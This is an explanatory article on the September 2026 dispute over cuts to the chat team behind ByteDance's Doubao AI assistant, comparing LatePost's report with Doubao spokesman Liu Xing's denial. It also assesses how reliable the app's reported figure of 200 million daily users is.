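# Doubao's 200 million daily users and the disputed cuts to its chat team

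## What is Doubao, and who builds it?

On 22 September 2026 LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that ByteDance was cutting about half of the roughly 50-person team behind general conversation in its AI assistant Doubao, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Two days later Liu Xing, Doubao's head of public relations, said claims of layoffs and a halved team were inaccurate. He said 11 people were affected, three of whom were leaving, according to TechNode's *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate* (2026). To judge between the two accounts, readers need to know how ByteDance divides the work on Doubao and what "self-media" means, since Liu used that term for the publishers he was correcting.

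### The app and its users

Doubao (豆包, "bean bun") is an AI assistant that ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, offers to consumers in China. People type or talk to it on a phone or in a web browser. It answers questions, searches the web and generates images. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, it also offers audio transcripts, podcasts and video. Everyday use is free, though ByteDance announced paid tiers in May 2026. The company runs a separate version abroad called Dola, which is not part of the dispute.

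Much of the use is ordinary work. Rocky Lee, a merchant in Xi'an who sells gadgets and pet products to foreign buyers, told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that he used Doubao and other AI tools to choose products, research markets and write sales scripts, in a story that The New Indian Express carried. Doubao also has a team for transactions, meaning purchases that a user makes with the assistant's help. Shopping of this kind still takes place in conversation, and Liu gave it as his example of where the session team's work had gone: in the statement that IT之家's *豆包公关负责人刘星回应“裁员、对话团队砍掉一半”传闻* reproduces, he wrote that people who moved to transactions were improving the dialogue there. (IT之家 is a Chinese technology news site, IT Home in English.)

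ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023, five months after the search company Baidu released its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. In *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*, Zhang (2024) reported for Bloomberg that Doubao had overtaken Ernie in downloads by the end of 2023, based on estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower. The lead was narrow at first. In the year to April 2024, Doubao had almost 9 million downloads on Apple devices, and Ernie had 8 million.

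The coverage measures an app's size by its daily active users (DAU), the number of different users who open it on a given day, and its monthly active users (MAU), the number who open it at least once in a month. Someone who opens the app only on Sundays counts towards the monthly figure but towards only one daily figure a week. Both figures also depend on which devices are counted. According to Zhang's article, in May 2024 Sensor Tower put Doubao at a little over 4 million monthly users on Apple's iOS, while ByteDance announced 26 million across mobile and PC.

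ByteDance also owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao, and it used both to steer people to Doubao. When Doubao passed 100 million daily users, TechNode reported that its growth had come largely from "organic" traffic, meaning visitors who arrive without paid advertising, and from the appeal of its image and video generators. People familiar with ByteDance's internal data said the company had spent less on marketing and acquiring users for Doubao than for any other ByteDance product that had reached that size.

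This claim comes from insiders and compares Doubao only with ByteDance's other apps. It probably also understates the real cost, since a rival would have to buy the exposure that ByteDance can give itself on Douyin. The claim still matters to the dispute because an app that draws its users from Douyin can keep growing for reasons that have little to do with the size of its chat team. A rising user count is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect of how many people that team needs.

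### Who does what inside ByteDance

Doubao is the name of both an app and a family of AI models. Different people at ByteDance make the two, but press reports often conflate them. For example, The Indian Express' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’* introduced a new model as an upgrade of the app.

The models come from Seed, a research division that ByteDance set up in 2023, with laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States. Seed also works on speech, vision and other fields besides language. On *Bytedance-Seed*, its profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, the division counts more than 50 applications that run on its models, including Doubao, the agent-building tool Coze and the image generator Jimeng. Doubao is the most visible of these, but a researcher no longer needed on it could move to other work within Seed.

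Seed's language group handles both main stages of training a language model, according to ByteDance Seed's *LLM*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of it. Post-training turns this general model into a usable assistant, for instance by showing it good answers and rewarding answers that score well. Seed advertises for student researchers in "reward modeling", which means building the models that do the scoring.

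Product Posttrain-Chat, one of the two teams in LatePost's story, is a department of Seed under Zhu Wenjia, according to IT之家's *拿下 2 亿日活跃用户后，消息称字节跳动豆包收缩对话团队*, a summary of the LatePost report. Its staff work with Doubao's product people to post-train Seed's base models for conversation, and deliver small models that the app calls directly. A small model generally costs less to run and answers faster than a large one, which matters a great deal for a free service with hundreds of millions of users. A parallel department, Product Posttrain-Work, does the same job for office tasks.

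The general session team, by contrast, is one of the product teams that turn Seed's models into an app. (A session is one continuous exchange between a user and a program.) In the same summary, LatePost described it as once the largest team inside Doubao, responsible for the app's conversational ability, including strategy and evaluation. Roughly, the session team worked out how the assistant should converse and checked how well it did, and Product Posttrain-Chat trained models to do it. LatePost wrote that both teams were shrinking. Liu's statement addressed only the session team.

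ByteDance employed about 120,000 people in 2025, and about 50 of them worked on the session team. Halving the team would greatly reduce one specialised group but barely change the company's headcount, so headlines that pair "200 million users" with "layoffs" put a very large number beside a small one.

Zhao Qi heads the product side. In more than ten years at ByteDance, he has run a shared department for user growth and an advertising platform, then moved to human resources to build up the company's AI staff. He came to Doubao in September 2025. In February 2026, AFP still named Alex Zhu, a co-founder of the app that became part of TikTok, as the leader of the Doubao team. If AFP was right, Zhao had held the top job for well under a year when LatePost named him as the person pushing the cuts.

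Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells the Doubao models to other companies. A customer's software sends text to a model over the internet, and the bill depends on the number of tokens, the units of text or other data that a model processes. One heavy user is ideaFlow, an interactive content platform whose founder spoke to AFP. The Doubao models were processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day in February 2026. By June the figure was more than 180 trillion, according to *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴：字節跳動內部拒絕AI模型蒸餾*, an article on 世界新聞網, the website of a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. These totals include business customers and ByteDance's other products, so they are a poor guide to how much people chat with the Doubao app.

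Feishu, which ByteDance sells abroad as Lark, is workplace software for sharing messages and documents. On 30 July 2026 ByteDance merged the Feishu and Doubao product teams, as TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) reported, and joined Feishu's marketing, sales and customer service staff to Volcano Engine. Feishu's head, Xie Xin, now reports to Zhao, and Tan Dai of Volcano Engine runs the combined sales organisation, according to IT之家's *字节跳动 CEO 梁汝波称坚持自研大语言模型、接受短期落后，回应豆包、飞书、火山引擎整合* (2026). The merger matters to the dispute because someone who moves from chat to Feishu's products now stays in Zhao's organisation.

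The merged teams' main new product is Doubao Work, which ByteDance launched on 25 August 2026. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* describes it as an agent-based office product that works closely with Lark. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps instead of only answering. ByteDance had already put one on a phone, the Nubia M153, where the Doubao assistant can see the screen and operate other apps. Scientific American gives filling in forms and organising files as examples of what it does. Chinese users also know "agent" in an unrelated sense, as the word for the chatbots with personalities that they could create and talk to inside Doubao until ByteDance withdrew the feature in July 2026 to comply with new rules.

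### LatePost and "self-media"

LatePost (晚点) is a newsroom known for exclusives and long reports about China's large technology companies. It publishes mainly on WeChat, the messaging app where organisations and individuals run public accounts. Its chief editor, Huang Junjie, said in an interview, Telum Media's *Telum Talks To... Huang Junjie, Chief Editor / Partner, LatePost*, that it had 14 reporters and editors and that the established business magazine *Caijing* was a minority shareholder. He also said that editors work over every story and that LatePost does not judge quality by page views. He has an interest in saying this, but LatePost does seem to have sources inside ByteDance. AFP's February article used a quotation that a Doubao employee had given to LatePost, and the September report again cites a person at ByteDance. Neither source is named, and an employee in one part of a reorganisation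 may see only part of it.

"Self-media" (自媒体, *zimeiti*) is a looser category. It generally refers to publishers on social platforms who do not belong to an official media institution. The Chinese word began as a translation of "we media", an American term for citizen journalism, but lost the civic meaning. In *What is Zimeiti?*, the media scholar Fang (2021) noted that nobody had ever defined the term clearly, and read 19 industry reports and the speeches from four annual conferences to learn how the trade uses it. Fang found the meaning clear enough within the trade, where self-media is a business that gathers attention and sells it. In a 2016 survey, 51 percent of those in the trade said they had come for the money. Most such accounts avoid original reporting, especially of hard news, because they have no licence for it, and rely on aggregation and softer material.

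ByteDance helped build this trade. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, spoke at the industry's conferences, and in 2015 Toutiao promised that at least 1,000 accounts on its platform would earn 10,000 yuan or more a month.

Officials distinguish self-media from other media by government approval. *Self-media accounts rule announced* (Cao, 2023), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, defines self-media as accounts that publish news or information and are neither run nor approved by the government. This definition includes professionals as well as amateurs. China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, cites 8am HealthInsight, a self-media account founded by former health reporters. The account had a strong reputation for its coverage until the authorities closed it in July 2023. LatePost is hard to classify by such criteria. Unlike the typical account in Fang's study,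 it has editors and reports its own stories, but it publishes mainly on WeChat, and its visible tie to the older press is a minority shareholder.

The label "self-media" suggests unreliability, and the state has reinforced that impression. In July 2023 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told platforms to make self-media accounts name their sources when posting about public affairs, and forbade the accounts to take words out of context. 新华网's *网信部门严管“自媒体”未规范标注信息来源行为* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, reports action against 3,704 accounts that had failed to label their sources properly, some of which used vague phrases such as "rumour online has it". That campaign concerned current affairs, not company news, but a spokesman who uses the term in China can expect readers to know its reputation.

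The reputation is sometimes deserved. In October 2026, self-media accounts revived a June figure from a listed company, which attributed 55 percent of China's AI token use to short dramas and video generation. The claim that half the country's computing power went to such dramas then began to trend. Zaobao's *豆包发言人指“一半算力用于视频和短剧”不实* reports Liu's reply that video models take only about 10 percent of ByteDance's computing power. The accounts had inflated an old and doubtful number, but Liu's reply does not refute it, because his figure covers computing power at one company and the original covered token use across China.

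In his September statement, Liu wrote that "media" had reported an organisational adjustment in the session team, and that "some self-media" had then turned it into layoffs and a halved chat team. On a literal reading, he blames only the accounts that repeated LatePost's story, but LatePost itself had already reported that the team would shrink by about half and that some of its members would lose their jobs.

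## What did LatePost report, and what did Doubao deny?

The dispute over Doubao's chat team ran from the evening of Tuesday 22 September 2026 to the morning of Thursday 24 September. This account of LatePost's story relies on summaries by other outlets, whose wording differs in ways that affect the argument.

### LatePost's report

IT之家 published the fullest summary the same evening. It reported that the session team was already losing people and was expected to end up at half its size. Some people would transfer to Doubao's monetisation team, Feishu and other teams, and ByteDance would cut the rest. "The rest" presumably means the others leaving the team, since otherwise nobody would remain in it.

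In the summary, "half" describes how much the team would shrink, and the summary gives no number for layoffs. If 25 people left a team of 50, ByteDance might be dismissing five of them or twenty. Anyone who took "half" as the share of the team being laid off was assuming more than LatePost reported.

LatePost also described several changes beyond the session team. Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao's product side, put a high value on output per employee, and after he arrived he split Doubao's independent evaluation team among the business groups. At Seed, Product Posttrain-Chat was shrinking because the business needed less of its work. Some of its staff had moved to Product Posttrain-Work, the sister department for office tasks, or to Horizon RL, another department (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards). The person leading the work of merging versions of the conversation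 model had changed twice in a month.

An earlier TechNode article on a reorganisation of Seed listed Horizon RL and both Posttrain departments among four new top-level departments in the foundation-model team. Anyone who moved between these departments therefore stayed in Seed, and a count of layoffs would not include them, even though they had stopped working on chat.

LatePost wrote that Doubao was not giving up on chat despite the reductions, and that the team was still improving it. The work might need fewer people, it said, because the post-training staff had merged the several small models behind Doubao's conversations into one around June. LatePost also cited a person at ByteDance who argued that if the company wanted to test a new direction later, it could catch up quickly by using Doubao's 200 million daily users and the product and algorithm skills it had built up.

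### The 23rd, and the "marginal product"

At 11:55 the next morning, the technology site DoNews ran *消息称豆包开始收缩对话团队* (2026) ("Doubao said to be starting to shrink its chat team"), which repeated the figures of about 50 people and about half. Much of the text matches IT之家's sentence for sentence, including a phrase meaning "learned from the report", which LatePost is unlikely to have written about itself. DoNews probably worked at least in part from IT之家's summary, so its agreement on "half" adds little independent evidence about what LatePost wrote.

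In the early evening, Beijing time, TechNode reported the story in English, with the same figure for the team but a more tentative claim about job losses. The Chinese summaries said ByteDance would cut those who did not transfer, while TechNode wrote that they "may be laid off".

Jimu News (极目新闻), an outlet in Hubei province, reported in *“员工感慨豆包成边缘产品”登上热搜，豆包公关负责人回应* (2026) that a phrase about a Doubao employee's lament was on a list of trending searches on the 24th. The employee had said that Doubao was now a "marginal product" (边缘产品) with more than 200 million daily users.

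Jimu News did not name the employee or say which team the person worked in. It introduced the remark straight after describing the media report on the session team, which suggests that LatePost was the source. However, neither IT之家 nor DoNews included the remark. It is therefore one anonymous person's opinion, reported secondhand. It presumably spread because few companies would call an app of that size marginal.

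It is hard to defend as a description of Doubao as a whole. ByteDance had just put the Doubao name on its new office product and merged Feishu's product team into Doubao's. 字母榜 (Zimubang), which writes about Chinese technology companies, lists other signs of expansion in a commentary from the evening of the 24th, *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026). A new generation of the Doubao phone came out on 16 September, and on the day of LatePost's report, Volcano Engine and the carmaker Deepal agreed to put a Doubao model into a new car.

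The remark makes more sense if the employee meant the chat product. LatePost's source at ByteDance described the audience as a base for the next product. An app can be indispensable to a company in that way and still be discouraging to work on, because the company sends its people and ambitions elsewhere. The two anonymous insiders may well have been describing the same situation, one in terms of company strategy and the other as someone who works on chat.

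### Liu Xing's post

Liu replied on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, on the morning of the 24th. The financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried his reply at 11:45 in *豆包对话团队砍掉一半？豆包回应* (2026), "Doubao chat team cut in half? Doubao responds". The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news site, ran the same text under the same headline early that afternoon.

Liu wrote that the change was only a reassignment of duties. He said some of the session team's functions had moved to Doubao's transactions team and the Doubao Work team, along with the people responsible for them, and that many were still doing the same work. According to Liu, the team had fewer than 50 members, and 11 people were affected, including the three who left. He called two phrases untrue, one about layoffs at "the Doubao that 200 million people use" and one about the chat team being cut in half.

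The phrase about layoffs at an app with 200 million users was an exaggeration that Liu had reason to correct. It implies that Doubao itself was laying people off on some scale, but LatePost had described reductions only in one product team of about 50 people and in one department of Seed. The phrase about the chat team being cut in half bluntly restated LatePost's own figure, if the IT之家 summary is accurate. By attributing that phrase to self-media, Liu avoided having to ask LatePost for a correction.

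He did not name any self-media account either, and readers could not easily have worked out whom he meant. The Phoenix news portal republished the articles by Jimu News and The Paper with a notice that users of its "self-media platform" had posted them, though neither outlet is self-media in the usual sense.

The headline of TechNode's English report said Doubao rejected reports of "mass layoffs", but Liu's post contains no equivalent of "mass". He denied 裁员 ("layoffs") of any size, which is a broader claim and harder to reconcile with three departures.

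### The figures compared

| | LatePost, as summarised on 22 and 23 September | Liu Xing, 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the session team | About 50 | Fewer than 50 |
| People leaving the team | About half, or 25 | 11 |
| People leaving ByteDance | Those who do not transfer; no number | 3 |
| Destinations | Doubao monetisation, Feishu and other teams | Doubao transactions and Doubao Work |
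| Product Posttrain-Chat | Shrinking | Not mentioned |
| Lead for merging versions of the conversation model | Changed twice in a month | Not mentioned |

On the size of the team the two accounts agree. "About 50" and "fewer than 50" both fit a team of 47 or 48.

The two accounts differ on how many people were leaving the team. Half of a 50-person team would be 25 people, 14 more than Liu's figure of 11. Since the team had fewer than 50 members, 11 people were more than 22 percent of it, and the three departures were more than 6 percent. In a team of 40, the shares would be 27.5 and 7.5 percent. Eleven people would be half the team only if it had 22 members, and a spokesman would be unlikely to describe a team of 22 as "fewer than 50".

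By Liu's own numbers, the change was still substantial. If 11 people left a team of at most 49, a single reorganisation removed more than a fifth of the team that looks after ordinary conversation in China's most used AI app. Calling that "only" an adjustment understates it, though the reduction was well short of half.

Eight of the 11 moved within the company. Liu's point that many of them do similar work is plausible, since someone who has tuned how an assistant answers general questions can also tune how it helps a user buy a kettle. But 字母榜 reasonably concluded that their focus would shift from everyday chat to conversation about purchases and office work. Three jobs were lost, but the effort ByteDance takes away from general chat is closer to that of 11 people, less whatever everyday chat gains from the movers' work in their new teams.

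The two accounts name different destinations, but these may be nearly the same. Doubao Work is partly built on Feishu, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). The July merger, which Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) described as a breakup of Feishu, had already joined the two product teams. A person who told LatePost "Feishu" and a spokesman who wrote "Doubao Work" could easily have meant the same teams. "Monetisation" and "transactions" could also overlap, because helping users to buy things is one way for an assistant to earn money. This is an inference, as neither LatePost nor Liu is on record as equating the names.

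### Half or a third?

The commentary by 字母榜 gives LatePost's forecast as a reduction of one third. A third of 50 is about 17 people, only six more than Liu's figure.

This could be a slip, but 字母榜 also differs from the earlier summaries in two other ways, and all three differences bring LatePost's account closer to Liu's. 字母榜 names Doubao Work as a destination, where IT之家 and DoNews had named Feishu. It also says LatePost reported that some "functions and people" would move to other teams, while the earlier summaries mention only people. Liu also wrote about functions moving and about Doubao Work.

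LatePost may have revised its story after publication, perhaps after ByteDance objected, and 字母榜 may have read the later version. WeChat allows only limited edits to published articles, but newsrooms can also replace an article or publish a different version on another platform. Alternatively, 字母榜 may have had Liu's post at hand and mixed some of his wording into its summary of LatePost's story. That would explain the references to Doubao Work and the functions, but not the figure of a third, which fits Liu's figures only if the team had 33 members.

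A silent revision therefore seems a slightly better explanation, though a single commentary is weak evidence for it. On the morning of the 24th, Jimu News still gave the planned reduction as about half. IT之家 reported Liu's denial the same day in an article that repeats several passages from LatePost, on Zhao and on the commercial limits of chat products, and mentions no correction. "About half" remains the best-supported figure, but it is less certain than the number of outlets repeating it suggests.

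### What counts as a layoff

Liu described the three departures as 离职, a term for leaving a job that covers both resignation and dismissal, and did not say which had happened. His claim that there were no layoffs would be accurate if all three had resigned, but most people would call it a layoff, however small, if ByteDance had abolished their posts and they had accepted severance. The public argument was mostly about the number 11 rather than how these three people came to leave.

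Article 41 of China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, covers what English speakers would call mass layoffs. It applies when an employer needs to dismiss at least 20 people, or fewer if they make up at least 10 percent of its workforce. The employer must explain the situation to the trade union or all staff 30 days in advance, listen to their views, and report its plan to the labour authorities. It also needs one of four grounds: restructuring under the bankruptcy law; serious business difficulties; a change of product, technology or business method that still leaves too many staff after it has altered their contracts; or another major change in the circumstances on which the contracts were based.

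Three departures are far below 20, and they would reach 10 percent only if the company employing them had 30 staff or fewer, since the legal percentage is based on the whole enterprise rather than one team. LatePost's larger figure would probably not have qualified either. If 25 people left the session team and six of them transferred, there would be 19 dismissals, one below the threshold. If the team shrank by a third, it could not have reached 20 even if nobody had transferred. The departures from this team alone were therefore never likely to count as "mass layoffs" in the legal sense, and Doubao would have conceded nothing by denying them. Dismissals elsewhere in the same enterprise could have changed the calculation, but neither account mentions any.

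### What the denial left unanswered

字母榜 noted the same day that Liu had not directly addressed the other changes in LatePost's report. He did not mention the shrinking of Product Posttrain-Chat, the transfers to its sister departments, the two changes of lead in a month or the breakup of the independent evaluation team. He also did not comment on whether Zhao had pushed for the cuts.

Liu's silence does not confirm these claims. He speaks for Doubao, and Product Posttrain-Chat belongs to Seed, so he may have thought it outside his remit. He may also have wanted to address only the part of the rumour that was trending on social media. But the unanswered claims matter to the larger question of whether ByteDance was putting less effort into chat. If LatePost was right about Product Posttrain-Chat, more than 11 people were leaving chat work. None of the summaries gives the size of that department,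 so the total is unknown.

The changes of lead are the hardest to interpret, because two new leads in a month could mean turmoil or an ordinary reshuffle after the post-training staff had merged their models. ByteDance did not deny LatePost's claim, which was specific enough to deny easily if it were false. But companies leave many false claims unanswered, and this one attracted far less attention than the one about headcount.

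### Could both accounts be right?

Timing is the simplest way to reconcile the two accounts. LatePost described a reduction in progress and forecast where it would end. Liu wrote in the past tense about functions and people that had already moved, and did not rule out further moves. If 11 people had moved by 24 September and others were due to follow, LatePost's forecast and Liu's count could both have been correct when they appeared.

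There are reasons to doubt this, though. Liu presented the 11 as the full extent of the reorganisation and did not suggest that more would follow. If he had concealed another 14 departures, nearly 50 people in the team would soon have known, and some of them were evidently willing to talk to reporters. Giving a false number would therefore have been riskier for him than choosing misleading words.

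Transfers to other teams don't explain the gap between LatePost's 25 and Liu's 11, because Liu's 11 already includes the eight people who transferred. Transfers could explain the disagreement over the word "layoffs" if LatePost counted everyone who left the team and Liu counted only those who lost their jobs.

A third possibility is that LatePost's source and Liu counted different people. The source may have included staff whom Liu left out, such as interns or contractors, or may have counted everyone who had left the team since Zhao arrived in September 2025, while Liu was describing a single round. Neither account offers direct evidence for this. The two accounts nearly agree on the size of the team, which is weak evidence against it, since counting members differently should have changed the total as well as the number leaving.

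LatePost's figure may also have been too high. A plan to halve the team could have existed and then changed, before the story ran or because of it, or a source may have passed on a rumour from inside the team as a decision. If LatePost did lower its forecast to a third, a few later transfers could close the remaining gap of six people. A mixture of timing and overestimation fits the evidence best, but this too is inference, and testing it would require a headcount from later in the autumn.

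### After September

Neither side seems to have published such a headcount, and the argument faded within days. Liu kept rebutting other stories, including the October claim about short dramas and computing power. On 28 October he responded to a rumour that Hengdian, a film studio complex in eastern China, had given ByteDance the faces and voices of 150,000 extras to train its models. He called it seriously untrue, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】傳橫店夥字節以15萬群演肖像聲音訓練大模型，豆包：嚴重失實* (2026). He wrote that the project was meant to turn film sets and similar assets into data that would help crews choose locations and prepare shoots. He said that Volcano Engine only provided technical support, that Hengdian or the licensors owned the data, and that any use of a person's face or voice would need that person's consent.

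In that case Liu denied the central allegation outright, saying the project's data would not be used to train ByteDance's models. In September he had disputed only how many people were involved and what to call the change.

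## How solid is the figure of 200 million daily users?

ByteDance does not appear to have announced that Doubao has 200 million daily users. The figure came from unnamed insiders, and news outlets repeated it until it seemed established. It is probably close, because it is consistent with outside estimates of Doubao's monthly audience, but none of those estimates confirms it.

### Where the figure came from

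The earliest report of the 200 million figure seems to be a June 2026 article by the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. An English version, *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* (Cheng, 2026), appeared on the news site KrASIA. Several people told 36Kr that Doubao had passed 200 million daily active users after the Lunar New Year on 17 February. That could mean any time from late February to June. It is also unclear from the article whether these people were counting only the phone app or also the website and desktop program.

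LatePost used the figure in September. IT之家's summary of the LatePost report includes it twice, once in a description of Doubao and once in a ByteDance insider's remark about an entry point with 200 million daily users. A second newsroom with sources inside the company adds some support, but LatePost's insider could have picked up the number from the press. TechNode later credited LatePost for the news about the team, but stated without attribution that Doubao had passed 200 million.

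In the reply that IT之家 reproduced, Liu Xing objected only to the talk of layoffs and a halved team, and gave no user figure of his own. His failure to dispute the 200 million figure is weak support for it at best, since a head of public relations has little reason to correct a flattering number.

ByteDance publishes some user figures but has been vaguer about the main Doubao app. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 November 2026 that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily users. *AI紅包大戰落幕* (聯合新聞網, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that during the Lunar New Year holiday Tencent announced more than 50 million daily and 114 million monthly users for its assistant Yuanbao, while ByteDance said only that Doubao had handled 1.9 billion interactions on New Year's Eve. That figure can't be converted into a number of users without knowing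 how many interactions each person made.

The figure for the previous milestone came from the same kind of source. In December 2025, people familiar with ByteDance's internal data said that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users, TechNode reported.

### How firms count active users

ByteDance can count users from its own servers, which record every device or account that opens Doubao. It still has to decide whether to count visits to the website, and whether someone who uses a phone and a laptop on the same day is one user or two. An outside firm has no access to those servers, so it typically observes a sample of devices and scales the result up to the whole population. The accuracy of its estimate depends on how well the sample represents that population.

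Firms also differ in which products they count. QuestMobile, a Beijing research firm whose estimates most analysts use, ranks "AI-native" apps, meaning standalone mobile apps built around a large model. According to CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026), QuestMobile counts these separately from browser plugins, websites, desktop programs and assistants preinstalled on phones. CIW infers that every user in the ranking sought out the app, which somewhat overstates the case for Doubao because ByteDance steers many people to it from Douyin.

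iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) covers more. It includes apps, websites and individuals who connect to a model through its programming interface, but it publishes an index instead of a headcount. The index divides a company's average daily users by the average for all the companies in the ranking and multiplies by 100. A company with a score of 300 therefore has three times the average audience, and a reader still doesn't know how many people that is.

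A third firm, Xsignal, counts Doubao's app and website together. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), a half-yearly review for the Beijing News, reported Xsignal's estimate for June 2026 as 528 million monthly users. QuestMobile's estimate for the same month was 382 million. Website visitors could account for much of the 146 million difference, but many presumably also have the app, and a firm that simply added the two audiences would count those people twice.

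In February 2026 the estimates differed by far more than such boundaries can explain. Alibaba began a large giveaway on 6 February to promote its assistant, Qwen. QuestMobile and AICPB, a website that tracks Chinese chatbots, both published daily figures for that month.

| Daily users, February 2026 | QuestMobile | AICPB |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao, early in the month | About 81 million (6 February) | About 25 million |
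| Doubao, New Year's Eve (16 February) | No figure found | Over 100 million |
| Qwen, before the giveaway | 7 million | Under 10 million |
| Qwen, at its peak | 73.5 million (7 February) | 30 million (16 February) |

The 81 million for Doubao is calculated from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, which put Qwen at 58 million, 23 million fewer than Doubao on the same day. QuestMobile's figure for Qwen on the next day comes from Michigan Public (2026). HK01's *千問與豆包 這個春節後中國AI進入「雙王時代」* (2026), an admiring article on a Hong Kong news site, gives that figure alongside 78.7 million for Doubao. AICPB's numbers come from another Reuters story, The Business Times' *ByteDance’s AI chatbot Doubao wins China holiday battle with 100 million users*. AICPB said Doubao's figure for 16 February was about four times its level early in the month, so the 25 million is the 16 February figure divided by four.

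QuestMobile's figure of 81 million for Doubao is much more believable than AICPB's 25 million, because it is close to the 100 million that insiders gave in December. If AICPB's figure were right, either the insiders had overstated the number by a factor of about four or the app had lost most of its users in two months, a loss that nobody reported.

AICPB did better with Yuanbao. Its figure of 50 million for the app's peak fits Tencent's announcement of "over 50 million", while Longport's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026), whose numbers for Qwen match QuestMobile's, gives only 40.5 million. The effects of sudden promotions are hard to measure from a sample, because the people they attract may not resemble the people in it. Nearly half of Qwen's orders during the giveaway came from county towns, according to HK01, so a sample weighted towards big cities would have missed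 many of them. It is not known whether AICPB's sample is weighted that way.

Tencent's figure of 50 million for Yuanbao was about 23 percent above Longport's estimate, and the insiders' 100 million for Doubao was about 23 percent above QuestMobile's 81 million, though the Doubao figures are two months apart. If the same gap held later, an app with 200 million daily users by ByteDance's count would have about 160 million by QuestMobile's. Two cases are too few to rely on, but they are a reason not to expect company figures to match QuestMobile's exactly.

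### From 100 million to 200 million

If the insiders were right both times, Doubao's daily users doubled within about six months of December 2025, and perhaps within three. Holiday promotions, including Doubao's role in the state broadcaster's New Year gala, explain part of the February peak. AICPB reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao all lost daily users afterwards, and it warned that Doubao would have trouble keeping those who had come for the gala.

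The monthly figures, by contrast, did not fall. QuestMobile put Doubao at 345 million monthly users in March 2026, 382 million in June and 419 million in September. CIW calculated that Doubao gained about 37 million users between March and June, while the whole category of AI-native apps gained about 59 million. Xsignal's estimate stayed at around 500 million from March onwards. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once that month, so daily use could have fallen without changing it, but the count would have dropped if the holiday audience had stopped using the app altogether.

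Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (March 2026) put Doubao's monthly users at 227 million, probably as of the end of 2025. The insiders' figure of 100 million daily users in December is 44 percent of that. The same share of QuestMobile's later monthly totals would be about 152 million daily users in March, 168 million in June and 184 million in September. For Doubao to reach 200 million daily users by June, people would also have had to open it on more days than before.

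By June the average user was opening Doubao 76.7 times a month, 66 percent more than a year earlier, and spending 143.7 minutes a month in it, 62 percent more. Apps usually see these averages fall as they grow, because people who join later tend to use them less. These figures make 200 million daily users by the summer easy to believe. The claim that Doubao reached that number soon after the Lunar New Year is harder to accept, since 200 million would have been 58 percent of its monthly users in March.

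The September total needs checking before anyone compares it with June's. In its account of QuestMobile's autumn report, IT之家 (2026) describes the 419 million as "de-duplicated total users". Earlier, the article uses the same term for whole companies, where it covers both apps and mini-programs, which are small programs that run inside another app, such as WeChat, without a separate installation. If Doubao's figure includes people who use it only through mini-programs, it is defined differently from June's 382 million, and some of the growth since then comes from that difference.

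QuestMobile's two figures for Doubao are probably comparable, because its figure for Douyin did not change between the same two periods. 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year Douyin had 1.029 billion monthly users and Doubao had 382 million. QuestMobile's September list has Doubao at 419 million and Douyin again at 1.029 billion. If QuestMobile had started counting mini-program users in September, Douyin's total should have risen, unless the app lost as many users as the change added. This isn't proof, because Douyin may have few users who reach it only through mini-programs.

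### Does 200 million fit the other numbers?

Two hundred million daily users would be 52 percent of Doubao's 382 million monthly users in June. At that rate, the average user would have opened it on about 16 of the month's 30 days.

QuestMobile's averages can be used to estimate how much each of 200 million daily users would use Doubao. Multiplying 76.7 launches per person by 382 million people gives about 29.3 billion launches in the month, or 977 million a day. Divided among 200 million people, that is 4.9 launches each. The same calculation for time gives about 9 minutes per person per day, or slightly under two minutes per launch. These figures are believable for someone who asks a few quick questions a day.

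But many other figures would also fit the calculation and imply believable habits. With 160 million daily users, each would open the app about six times a day and spend 11 minutes in it. With 100 million, each would use it on eight days of the month, opening it about ten times and spending 18 minutes in it on each of those days. A much larger figure, such as 350 million, would be implausible because it would mean that nearly everybody who used Doubao in June did so almost every day.

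The calculation also mixes sources. The 200 million is an insider figure that may include the website and desktop program, while QuestMobile's monthly total and averages cover only the mobile app. If 20 million of the daily users did not use the mobile app, its true share would be 47 percent. Xsignal's broader total of 528 million would lower the share to 38 percent. All of these shares are possible for an app that people use for homework, recipes and work. The evidence supports about as much as saying that Doubao has around 200 million daily users by the company's own count.

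### People opened the app less often in September

QuestMobile's autumn report, published on 3 November, contained the first sign of weakness. In September the average Doubao user opened the app 72.0 times, down 6.1 percent from June, and spent 132.5 minutes in it, down 7.8 percent. The number of users rose by nearly 10 percent over the same period. Both months have 30 days, so the declines are not due to a difference in month length.

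每日经济新闻 (2026), in *AI入口大战接近尾声？*, reported the figures under a hashtag about Doubao's users asking it an average of 2.4 questions a day. That is 72 launches divided by 30 days, but QuestMobile counted launches, not questions, and a person can ask ten questions in one launch or none. The average also includes days when a user did not open the app. If 200 million people opened it on a given day, they would average about five launches each.

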